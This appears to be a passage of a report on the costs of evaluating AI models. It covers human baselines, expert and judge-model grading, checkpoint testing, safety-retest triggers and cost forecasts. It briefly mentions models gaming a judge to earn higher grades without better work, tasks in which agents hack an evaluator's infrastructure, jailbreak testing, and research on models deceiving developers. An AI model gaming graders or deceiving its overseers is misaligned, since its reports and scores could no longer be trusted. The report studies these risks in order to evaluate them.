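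According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), models could already complete many of the 8-hour tasks by late 2025, so METR was building longer ones. For its assessment of risks at four AI companies in early 2026, METR also used tests that don't require timing people. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes eight open-ended challenges (including hacking METR's infrastructure) and the MirrorCode tasks, in which the agent rebuilds whole programs. Three baselines for the bioinformatics toolkit, at an estimated 2 to 17 weeks each, would cost between $24,000 and $204,000 at $100 an hour. Automatically checking whether the rebuilt program works costs very little and still shows that the agent did a job that would take a person weeks, though the exact number of weeks remains uncertain.

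Another approach is to predict human times from models' results. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes this because new benchmarks appear too quickly to run a separate human study for each one. The predictions are only as good as the human times used to calibrate them. They are weakest for tasks longer than any that people have completed under test conditions, which are the most expensive tasks to baseline. The method is also somewhat circular, because it uses models' results to set the human scale on which those models are then measured.

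### Grading by experts

Evaluators can reuse a baseline for every model they test, but they have to grade each new model's work. The best-documented example of such grading is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Its public part contains 220 tasks, such as preparing a legal memo or a sales forecast. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*).

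Each model produced three answers to each task, and three experts graded each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. At that price, grading one model would cost about $170,000. Later reviews of the same task should go faster because the expert already knows the files, but the average comparison still took more than an hour. At one hour per comparison and the same wages, grading one model would cost about $94,000. Both estimates are probably too low, because the experts had an average of 14 years' experience and would usually earn more than the median.

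Patwardhan and colleagues report that a human expert cost $361 per task, 474 times as much as GPT-5, so each of the model's answers cost about 76 cents. All 660 answers therefore cost roughly $500, less than 1% of the grading bill.

A smaller design would save most of the money. Using one answer per task and one grader per answer would take 220 comparisons and cost about $19,000 at $86 each. With the variances assumed in the earlier examples, the standard error would be 3.4 points, compared with 2.7 points for nine independent comparisons per task. The actual improvement from using nine would be a little smaller, because three graders judge each answer and their comparisons aren't fully independent. An evaluator testing several models can also have the same expert rank their work together, so that the expert reads the brief and reference files once for all the models.

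Grading for the Remote Labor Index was much faster. Three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept each piece of work, and the majority decided. Each person took 11.4 minutes on average per project, so grading one agent on the 230 private projects took about 131 hours of work. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $6,600.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the graders agreed 94.4% of the time. But the best agent in October 2025 completed only 2.5% of the projects, and two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. High agreement on obvious failures, such as corrupt files or an 8-second video in place of an 8-minute one, is weak evidence of how graders would handle good work. When they had to choose the better of two agents' work or call it a tie, they agreed only 56.9% of the time and needed 17.4 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect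 agreement on acceptance to fall as agents improve, and suggest using more experienced graders with more time, so the $6,600 is probably too low for a stronger agent.

Epoch AI graded models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, held the models to the standards they expect of colleagues, and acknowledge that this took more work than most standard benchmarks. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The tasks come from one organisation, so the result may not carry over to other employers. But someone deciding whether to give a model this kind of work would have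 learned more from the hand grading than from the index.

### What a judge model can replace

Judge models work well when there is a short reference answer. Phan and colleagues used o3-mini to grade Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge only had to recognise equivalent answers, such as a fraction and its decimal. An expert would add little to such a comparison. The price still depends on the judge chosen, as PaperBench's grading costs showed.

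For professional work, a judge has to decide what counts as good. OpenAI built one for GDPval from GPT-5 and measured its agreement with experts as:

> agreement = average of (1 − |expert's grade − judge's grade|)

A grade is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The judge agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

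The judge's errors differ from those of experts in a way that the 5-point gap doesn't measure. When experts disagree because of personal taste, adding more experts brings the average closer to the profession's view, but if a judge consistently prefers one style, having it grade more answers doesn't remove the error. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their judge agreed less with experts when it graded capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. A developer that uses its own model as the judge could therefore overrate its models against competitors'.

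The GDPval judge also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. It had no internet access, could run only Python code and handled sounds other than speech poorly. Mazeika and colleagues rejected judge models for the Remote Labor Index because grading meant opening dozens of file types and inspecting things like 3D models. They had also tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

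Having experts check only a sample of the judge's grades saves less here than in the earlier example. The formula for the share to check applies only if the two graders' disagreement rate is below the variance of the grades, which is at most 25% for pass-or-fail results. If ties are rare, GDPval's judge and experts disagree on about 34% of answers, so the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to have experts grade everything. A sample can still reveal a large bias. Having experts grade 100 random comparisons would cost $8,600 and show how much the judge overrates a model, to within about 11 points. Grading 400 would cost $34,400 and reduce that margin to about 6 points.

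Human grading is easiest to justify when the AI judge comes from the same developer as one of the models being tested, when the work is visual or hard to specify, or when a decision depends on an absolute standard. A biased AI judge is often good enough for comparing weekly versions of one model, because much of its bias affects every version. An expert should still check the grades occasionally, since a model trained against a judge can learn to get higher grades without doing better work.

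### One-off costs and costs that return

Writing questions and setting baselines are mostly one-off costs, so their cost per model falls as more models are tested, as with the chemistry questions. The costs of model usage and grading recur with every model. The number of models over which an evaluator can spread the one-off costs depends on how long the benchmark stays useful. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier with a score of 98%, less than two years after the first version of the benchmark appeared. If an evaluator tests two models a month for 22 months, a $600,000 baseline adds about $13,600 to the cost of testing each of the 44 models. If the tasks leak after six months and developers train on them, the baseline is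 spread over only 12 models and adds $50,000 to each.

This gives evaluators a strong financial reason to keep expensive tasks private. Mazeika and colleagues released only 10 of their 240 projects, and METR shares few of its longer tasks. A benchmark of unpublished software flaws doesn't last long even if it is kept secret, because each flaw loses its value once the software's maker fixes it. If ten flaws cost $750,000 and the evaluator can test only five models before the fixes are released, the flaws alone cost $150,000 per model.

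Longer tasks take models longer to master, but each extra month costs more than the last. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI once estimated for cyber tasks. Tasks four times as long would stay useful for another 9.4 months. If three people are paid $100 an hour to do each of 50 tasks, going from 10-hour to 40-hour tasks adds $450,000 to the cost of the baseline. Going from 40 to 160 hours adds $1.8 million for the same 9.4 months.

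GDPval avoids saturation in another way. Patwardhan and colleagues compare each model's work with a human's, and they can replace the human work with a stronger model's once most models beat it. The tasks could therefore last for years, but the experts have to be paid for each new model. Here is how that design compares with 50 automatically scored tasks of 40 hours each:

| | Automatic scoring with human baselines | Expert comparisons, as in GDPval |
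|---|---|---|
| One-off human work | $600,000 | $79,000 |
| Cost that returns with each model | $10,000 | $94,000 |
| Average over 5 models | $130,000 | $110,000 |
| Average over 20 models | $40,000 | $98,000 |
| Average over 50 models | $22,000 | $96,000 |

The $79,000 is what the human work for GDPval's 220 public tasks would cost at $361 per task. The table leaves out the cost of writing and checking tasks in both designs. Automatic scoring becomes cheaper than expert comparisons once seven models are evaluated, but it can't always replace them because an automatic test can't assess most of the work that GDPval covers.

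Some one-off costs recur because tasks need maintenance. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 of the original 170. If an update makes a task easier or harder, its old human times no longer apply. A team that changed 10 of its 50 tasks enough to need new baselines would pay another $120,000 at 40 hours each. It would also have to rerun earlier models on those tasks to keep the scores comparable.

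## Repeating evaluations across checkpoints, variants and releases

A developer rarely tests a model just once. Before a release, it may test several *checkpoints* (versions saved partway through training), versions with and without safeguards, several effort settings and the final model. After the release, it has to decide whether to repeat the tests for each update.

### Checkpoints and the cost of training

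Pythia, a family of small open models from the research group EleutherAI, is the classic example of how checkpoints multiply. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained each of eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on two versions of the same text, which made 16 models. For each model they saved one checkpoint before training, ten during the first 512 steps and one after every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model and 2,464 in all.

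Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, remarked that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. A rough calculation for the largest Pythia model supports this:

- Training: a model needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. With 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that takes about 48,000 GPU-hours if the chips, Nvidia A100s, run at 40% of their top speed.
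- Evaluation: HELM took 540 GPU-hours on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. Scaled down to 12 billion, that is 324 hours per checkpoint, or about 50,000 for all 154.

For a frontier model, evaluation costs much less relative to training. Training costs grow with both the size of the model and the amount of training text, while evaluation costs don't depend on the amount of training text. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes evaluation as a rounding error for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. If a broad suite costs $6,000 per checkpoint, testing 154 checkpoints would cost $924,000, or about 1% to 2% of the training cost.

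Researchers with small budgets usually test a sample of the checkpoints. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used seven evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints for most experiments because its budget didn't cover testing them all. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested all 154 checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model but only 20 of each larger one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models on six benchmarks, or at least 2,196 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

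Testing fewer checkpoints makes it harder to tell when a change happened. Biderman and colleagues found that the larger Pythia models began to do better on tasks whose terms appeared often in the training text after about 65,000 steps. With seven checkpoints about 20,000 steps apart, a researcher could still see this change but could date it only to within 20,000 steps, rather than within 1,000 using the full set. The researcher would also be unable to see changes that happened within the first few hundred steps.

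### Fifty runs of the same suite

Suppose a developer tests five checkpoints of a frontier model, each with and without safeguards, at five effort settings. At $6,000 per suite, roughly the earlier estimate for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort with good caching, the bill is:

> 5 checkpoints × 2 variants × 5 effort settings × $6,000 = $300,000

This overstates the cost, because Astra cost only a quarter as much per task at low effort as at maximum. If the five settings cost $1,500, $2,500, $3,500, $4,500 and $6,000, testing all five costs $18,000, which is three times the cost of testing the maximum alone rather than five. The full matrix then costs $180,000.

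Safety measures can add to this cost. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI monitors every evaluation that involves tools. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers, though this varies widely. If every task in the matrix used tools, monitoring would add about $36,000.

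The developer needs to test the model both with and without safeguards because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, calls for capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffold. These tests approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, while tests with safeguards on measure what an ordinary user would get.

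Results at lower effort settings matter mainly to customers. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at all five effort settings in September, and at each one, no other model matched its score for less money. A buyer choosing between the settings would want all five results. Someone checking whether the model is dangerous mostly needs the result at the top setting, although Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly better at its second-highest setting than at its maximum.

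### Which runs to drop

Here is how the developer could shrink the matrix step by step. Each plan includes the cuts in the rows above it:

| Plan | Suite runs | Cost | What the developer no longer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 50 | $180,000 | |
| Test earlier checkpoints only at maximum effort | 18 | $84,000 | How the benefit of extra effort changed during training |
| Test earlier checkpoints only without safeguards | 14 | $60,000 | When a safeguard began to work, or stopped working |
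| Test the final model without safeguards only at maximum effort | 10 | $48,000 | How much the safeguards change scores at lower effort |
| Use a tenth of the questions for earlier checkpoints | 10, four of them short | $26,400 | Small changes between checkpoints |

The ten-run plan still includes every checkpoint, both variants and every effort setting at least once. This fits the advice of Perlitz and colleagues to cover each source of variation broadly instead of paying for every combination. Customers will never use most of the dropped combinations. But if employees use an earlier checkpoint for their own work, it needs tests with its safeguards on. OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before staff could widely use them as coding agents, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

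For the last cut, the developer should remove questions from each benchmark rather than drop whole benchmarks. Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM's ranking of models barely changed with far fewer questions, but that dropping whole scenarios made it much less reliable. Agent benchmarks are smaller, so a 90% cut may be too much for them.

### What triggers a new round of safety tests

Developers have published rules for when to repeat their tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies address how often to evaluate. The triggers in three of them differ considerably:

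| Policy | Compute growth | Elapsed time | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (May 2025, replaced in February 2026) | Gain equivalent to 4 times the training compute | Six months of accumulated improvements | Measured through the compute equivalent |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 | No fixed trigger | Risk report every three to six months | Extra analysis if a newly released model is "significantly more capable" |
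| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | No fixed trigger | No fixed trigger | Every new frontier model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 | No fixed trigger | No fixed trigger | Every new frontier model, and later versions with gains that could undermine the case for releasing them |

Anthropic's compute trigger covered improvement from any source. If a better training method improved a model as much as quadrupling its training compute would have, the model needed a full assessment. A model below both triggers needed no further testing unless the executive responsible for the policy decided otherwise.

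Anthropic originally tested at least every three months. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024, after finding that the shorter schedule led teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing. Anthropic (2026) describes a round that finished three days late, which gave its teams time to improve their methods and produced better results. A strict timetable can therefore use up staff time that would be better spent improving the tests.

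The current policies leave more to the developer's judgement. This saves money on minor updates, but outsiders can't easily predict when the next full round will come or check whether one was due. A developer could use a phrase like "significantly more capable" to justify testing almost every release or very few. Anthropic's new policy still has one firm deadline for models used only internally. If the company decides that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

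OpenAI's experience with Astra in August 2026 showed the value of testing a model before it is finished. After a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), 27 days before releasing the model. Finding this early gave it time to tighten security around the checkpoints and monitor all use of Astra with tools. A test just before release would have come too late to protect against what the model might do inside the company. OpenAI has since put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it has evaluated smaller ones, and it says it will revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment.

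### Several models in one release, and several releases in a season

One release can contain several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, covers three: Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI assigned each of them a risk level. It first published the card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had to add to it repeatedly within four weeks:

- On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on the HealthBench medical tests because it had set up the original evaluations incorrectly.
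- The same day it added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- It also changed some of its alignment evaluations and published new Astra results on the changed versions.
- On 29 September it added information about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

OpenAI also warns in the card that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable with new ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change. A developer that changes its suite and wants to compare a new model with two predecessors therefore has to retest the old models too, paying for three runs, or $18,000 at $6,000 each. According to OpenAI, later comparisons may use a later version of a model than the one it tested at launch, so two different scores under one name may both be correct.

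Google DeepMind's releases came even faster. Artificial Analysis noted that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. At the prices in the example, evaluating all four models would cost $192,000 under the ten-run plan and $720,000 under the full matrix. An outside evaluator who tested only the released versions, at five effort settings each, would pay $72,000. If a developer kept up that pace and published a risk report every three to six months, as Anthropic does, it would release between 7 and 15 models between reports.

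### When an old result can stand for a new version

Few developers could run every test on every release at this pace, so they need to know when an earlier result still applies. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model made from one already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold, unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This rule covers models that are *distilled* (smaller models trained to imitate the original), *fine-tuned* (given some extra training) or *quantised* (stored with less precise parameters).

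This is reasonable for distilled and quantised models, which are usually somewhat less capable than the original. It is riskier for fine-tuning, which can teach a model something the original couldn't do. A model fine-tuned on thousands of successful cyberattacks should have new cyber tests, even if its general scores have barely changed.

Safeguard results are harder to carry over. A smaller copy may be less capable of causing harm but worse at refusing harmful requests. A developer could reuse the original's capability result as a rough upper limit and rerun the cheaper tests of refusals and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals).

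A capability result can also become outdated when the model hasn't changed. Better scaffolds and prompts may improve the same model's performance, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower limit on what the model can do. Anthropic's old six-month trigger covered this case too, because it counted better prompting and scaffolding as accumulated improvements.

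### When the final model differs from the one tested

Full assessments take time, and training often continues while they run. The final model may have skills that the tested checkpoint lacked, or further safety training may have made it refuse questions it can answer. It may also be released with tools that the testers didn't have.

One way to allow for later gains is to react before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind sets *alert thresholds*, which should flag a model that might reach a dangerous capability level before its next full assessment. In simplified form:

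> alert threshold = dangerous score − expected gain before the next full assessment − margin of error

Suppose experts consider a model dangerous if it solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Recent models gained up to 8 points between full assessments, and the score has a margin of error of 5 points. Subtracting both from 60% gives an alert threshold of 47%, so a checkpoint that scores 50% needs a closer look. This threshold would be too high if a new training method produced a much larger gain. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked for informal forecasts of this gain and called forecasting it an open research question.

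### A cheap test that triggers the full suite

A *screening test* is a small, cheap evaluation that decides whether a new version needs the full one. Google DeepMind screens checkpoints after each round of post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. It considers the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may also run short versions of its safety tests. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers. If the results leave doubt, its safety advisers can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

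Suppose a developer produces 20 versions in a year. Four of them are 10 points better than the last fully tested model, and the other 16 are no better. The full suite has 1,000 tasks and costs $6,000. The developer screens each version on a random sample of tasks and runs the full suite if the score is at least 5 points higher than the old model's on the same tasks. With the variances from the earlier paired comparison, the average results are:

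| Plan | Full suites triggered | Total cost | Improved versions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suite for every version | 20 | $120,000 | Almost none |
| Screen with 100 tasks ($600) | 5.9 | $47,000 | 0.6 of 4 |
| Screen with 400 tasks ($2,400) | 4.3 | $74,000 | 0.1 of 4 |

The smaller screen saves the most money, but it has a 16% chance of missing each improved version. The larger one reduces that to about 2%, which is probably worth the extra $27,000 for dangerous capabilities. Keeping the small screen and lowering the trigger from 5 points to zero would also reduce the chance of a miss to about 2%, but half of the unimproved versions would then trigger the full suite, raising the total cost to about $83,000.

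The screen should compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, as Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy specify. Suppose five updates since then have each added 3 points, or 15 in total. The 100-task screen would trigger the full suite about a third of the time if it compared the fifth update with the fourth, but about 98% of the time if it compared the fifth update with the last fully tested model.

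The choice of screening tasks matters as much as their number. A screen of general science and coding questions could miss a version that has improved only at hacking. Adding a few tasks from each dangerous-capability test would make the screen more likely to catch such a change, though the developer would have to keep those tasks out of the training data.

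## Forecasting next year's bill

Evaluators also have to budget for unreleased models, and published price trends seem to support conflicting forecasts. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, but the newest models have not become cheaper to evaluate.

### The price of a fixed score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter. At that rate, about 8% (0.53⁴) of the original cost remains after a year, a roughly 13-fold drop.

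Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, so the cost of a 1,000-question test would have dropped from about $300 to 40 cents. The reported 725-fold fall is an extreme case, since the average trend gives a fall of about 47-fold over 18 months.

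How fast costs fall depends on the subject and on how long ago a model first reached the score. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. For a newly reached score, they fell 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later they were falling 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

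The evidence for software work is weaker. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated how the cost of a run at a given score changed over time, excluding any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench estimate rests on only 13 observations, and its 90% range for the yearly change runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half.

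Token prices have fallen much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale that draws on 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% range: 10% to 59%). Price cuts on existing models averaged about 7% a year. Most of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

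Zhu's 40% figure is based on token prices across the whole market, while Roodman's 13-fold figure is based on the cheapest way to get the answers. Zhu also looked at the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test Roodman's result.

### Why the newest model still costs more

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running each benchmark on the model that held the record at the time. That cost grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This estimate is very rough because the study includes only five to seven record holders per benchmark. Across all the models in the data, whatever their scores, the cost of a run stayed level or rose.

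Both trends can be true at once. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark for $1,000 this year. Next year a small model scores 50% for $100, and the new best model scores 80% for $3,000. The price of a 50% score has fallen tenfold, but an evaluator who has to test the best model pays three times as much. The forecast therefore depends on what stays the same from one year to the next:

| What stays the same | Source | Change in a year |
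|---|---|---|
| The score, using the cheapest model that reaches it | Roodman | 13 times cheaper |
| The score, among the best-value models | Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| The level of capability, priced per token | Zhu | 40% cheaper |
| The model itself, priced per token | Zhu | 7% cheaper |
| The benchmark, run on models in general | Gundlach and colleagues | Level or rising |
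| The benchmark, run on the record holder | Gundlach and colleagues | 3 to 18 times more expensive |

Newer models score higher partly because they use more computing. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the cost of the run. The effect was much smaller on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

Frontier token prices can also jump. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the price OpenAI was then charging for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Evaluation costs rose much less. Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol on the Intelligence Index. On the firm's coding agent index, Astra cost about 15% more because it used a third as many tokens.

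### What longer tasks would cost

For agent evaluations, the length of the tasks is likely to matter more than the price of tokens. Tasks have to get harder as models improve, or the suite becomes saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. Over a year, the doubling gives:

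> growth in task length = 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Tasks at the limit of next year's models would therefore take people about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If token use scales with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, as in AISI's data, each run would need 5 to 10 times as many tokens (10^0.7 to 10^1.0).

Suppose an evaluator runs a suite the size of METR's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs of each task, or about 1,000 runs in total. At an assumed $10 per run, model usage costs $10,000 per model today. In a year's time it would cost:

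| Token price of the newest model | Today's tasks | Tasks 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth lower, like GPT-6.2 Astra's compared with GPT-6 Astra's | $8,000 | $40,000 to $80,000 |
| Unchanged | $10,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| 2.5 times higher, as at GPT-6 Astra's launch | $25,000 | $125,000 to $250,000 |

The calculation assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, that the evaluator lengthens every task to match, and that next year's models use as many tokens as today's on a task of the same length. The bill would stay at $10,000 only if the newest model's token price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 in a year. In Zhu's data, the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year.

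The table shows costs at the end of the year. If tasks lengthen steadily and the evaluator tests ten models at even intervals during the year, the average run would use 2.5 to 4 times as many tokens as today. At unchanged prices, the ten evaluations would cost about $250,000 to $390,000, compared with $100,000 if the tasks stayed the same. A second year at the same pace would cost $1.3 million to $4 million.

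In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk given less than a year after reasoning models emerged, Cottier put the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". The talk gives no breakdown, but in this example model usage alone reaches that level in the second year.

Human work would add to the total. Baselines would take ten times as many hours, and models can't yet take over the design of new tests. METR had models design evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

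### What would change the estimate

A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference after a year. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which METR attributes to a slightly different mix of tasks. AISI's earlier estimate for cyber tasks was slower:

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in task length in a year | Growth in tokens per run |
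|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, January 2026 | 17 times | 7 to 17 times |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 10 times | 5 to 10 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks | 6 times | 3.5 to 6 times |

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change either way would make next year's tasks 8 to 13 times as long. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to METR's newest tasks, the 270-hour figure could be from about 120 to 620 hours.

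Past growth may also be a poor guide to tasks this long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes models from the easier range could overestimate growth for models whose horizons now exceed a day.

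Horizons on everyday work are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. An evaluator whose tasks resemble this messier work could lengthen those tasks more slowly and spend less on tokens, though probably more on human grading.

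The token estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI's exponent comes from tasks far shorter than 270 hours, and newer models may need fewer tokens for the same work. If next year's best agent used a third as many tokens, as Astra did compared with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, the increase would be 1.7 to 3.3 times. But a scaffold that never shortened its record would send about a hundred times as much input over ten times as many steps.

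An evaluator could also keep the old tasks and accept a less certain result. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its suite at the time. As that suite became saturated, the results also grew more sensitive to the method of analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

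### Which evaluations can wait

If Epoch AI's average trend applies, a score that costs $10,000 to reach today will cost about $5,300 in three months and $800 in a year. The saving comes from switching to a cheaper model that reaches the same score. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model can't switch, because it has to test that model. Testing it a year later would cost almost as much and would come too late to inform the release.

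Falling prices are a reason to test early. Cottier argues that once a frontier model gains a capability, it soon becomes much cheaper and more widely accessible, so an expensive test today gives warning of what many people will be able to do later. The talk cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Even at 13-fold a year, a cyberattack that takes $10,000 of model usage today would take about $800 in a year and $60 in two.

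Tests for dangerous capabilities can't wait if decisions about release, internal use or security measures depend on the result. Safeguard tests can't wait either, because users can start looking for ways around the safeguards on the first day. Evaluators with limited staff still have to choose which models to test. METR's time-horizon process usually takes at least one to two weeks. In May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI.

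Research that needs a certain level of ability, but no particular model, can often wait. A team studying how prompts or judge models affect scores could do the same experiment next year with a much cheaper model. Extra runs to narrow the margin of error on an old score can also wait if no decision depends on them, but waiting saves little because the runs need the original model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the prices of some older models rose, generally because cheap hosts had stopped offering them.

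Teams have to start building new tasks early. AISI's hardest simulated company network took five months to build, and if horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 2.6-fold in that time. A team that starts now, when the best public models reach 27 hours, would need to design tasks of about 70 hours to match the models available when the test is ready.

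## Who pays

AI developers, governments and charitable donors provide most of the money for evaluations. Developers also provide free model usage and early access to unreleased models. Evaluators need funding when they start building tests, which may be the year before the tests are used.

### Developers

Developers run their own tests at compute cost, not list price. At the ratio estimated from Anthropic's accounts, 58 cents on the dollar, the $180,000 matrix of 50 suite runs would cost a developer less than about $104,000. At the same ratio, giving an evaluator $1 million of API credits would save the evaluator that amount but cost the developer less than about $580,000, and much less if the processors would otherwise have been idle.

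Developers also hire outside organizations for specific jobs. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, and a 2026 test of Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. OpenAI, which commissioned FrontierMath, paid Epoch AI again in 2026 for an audit of the benchmark's data. The list gives no prices and may leave out engagements under $30,000.

Developers are unlikely to pay for some tests. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, wants outsiders to examine training runs as well as finished models. According to MINT's research newsletter, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo expects these assessments to be affordable because they run alongside training and don't delay a release. But it doubts that developers will buy them as help with debugging. A developer's own engineers are better placed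 to fix known problems, and outsiders are most useful for problems the developer has little reason to look for. If developers bought only the tests they wanted, someone else would have to pay for the rest.

### Government institutes

In mid-2026, AISI reported funding of £66 million per financial year (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound) and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

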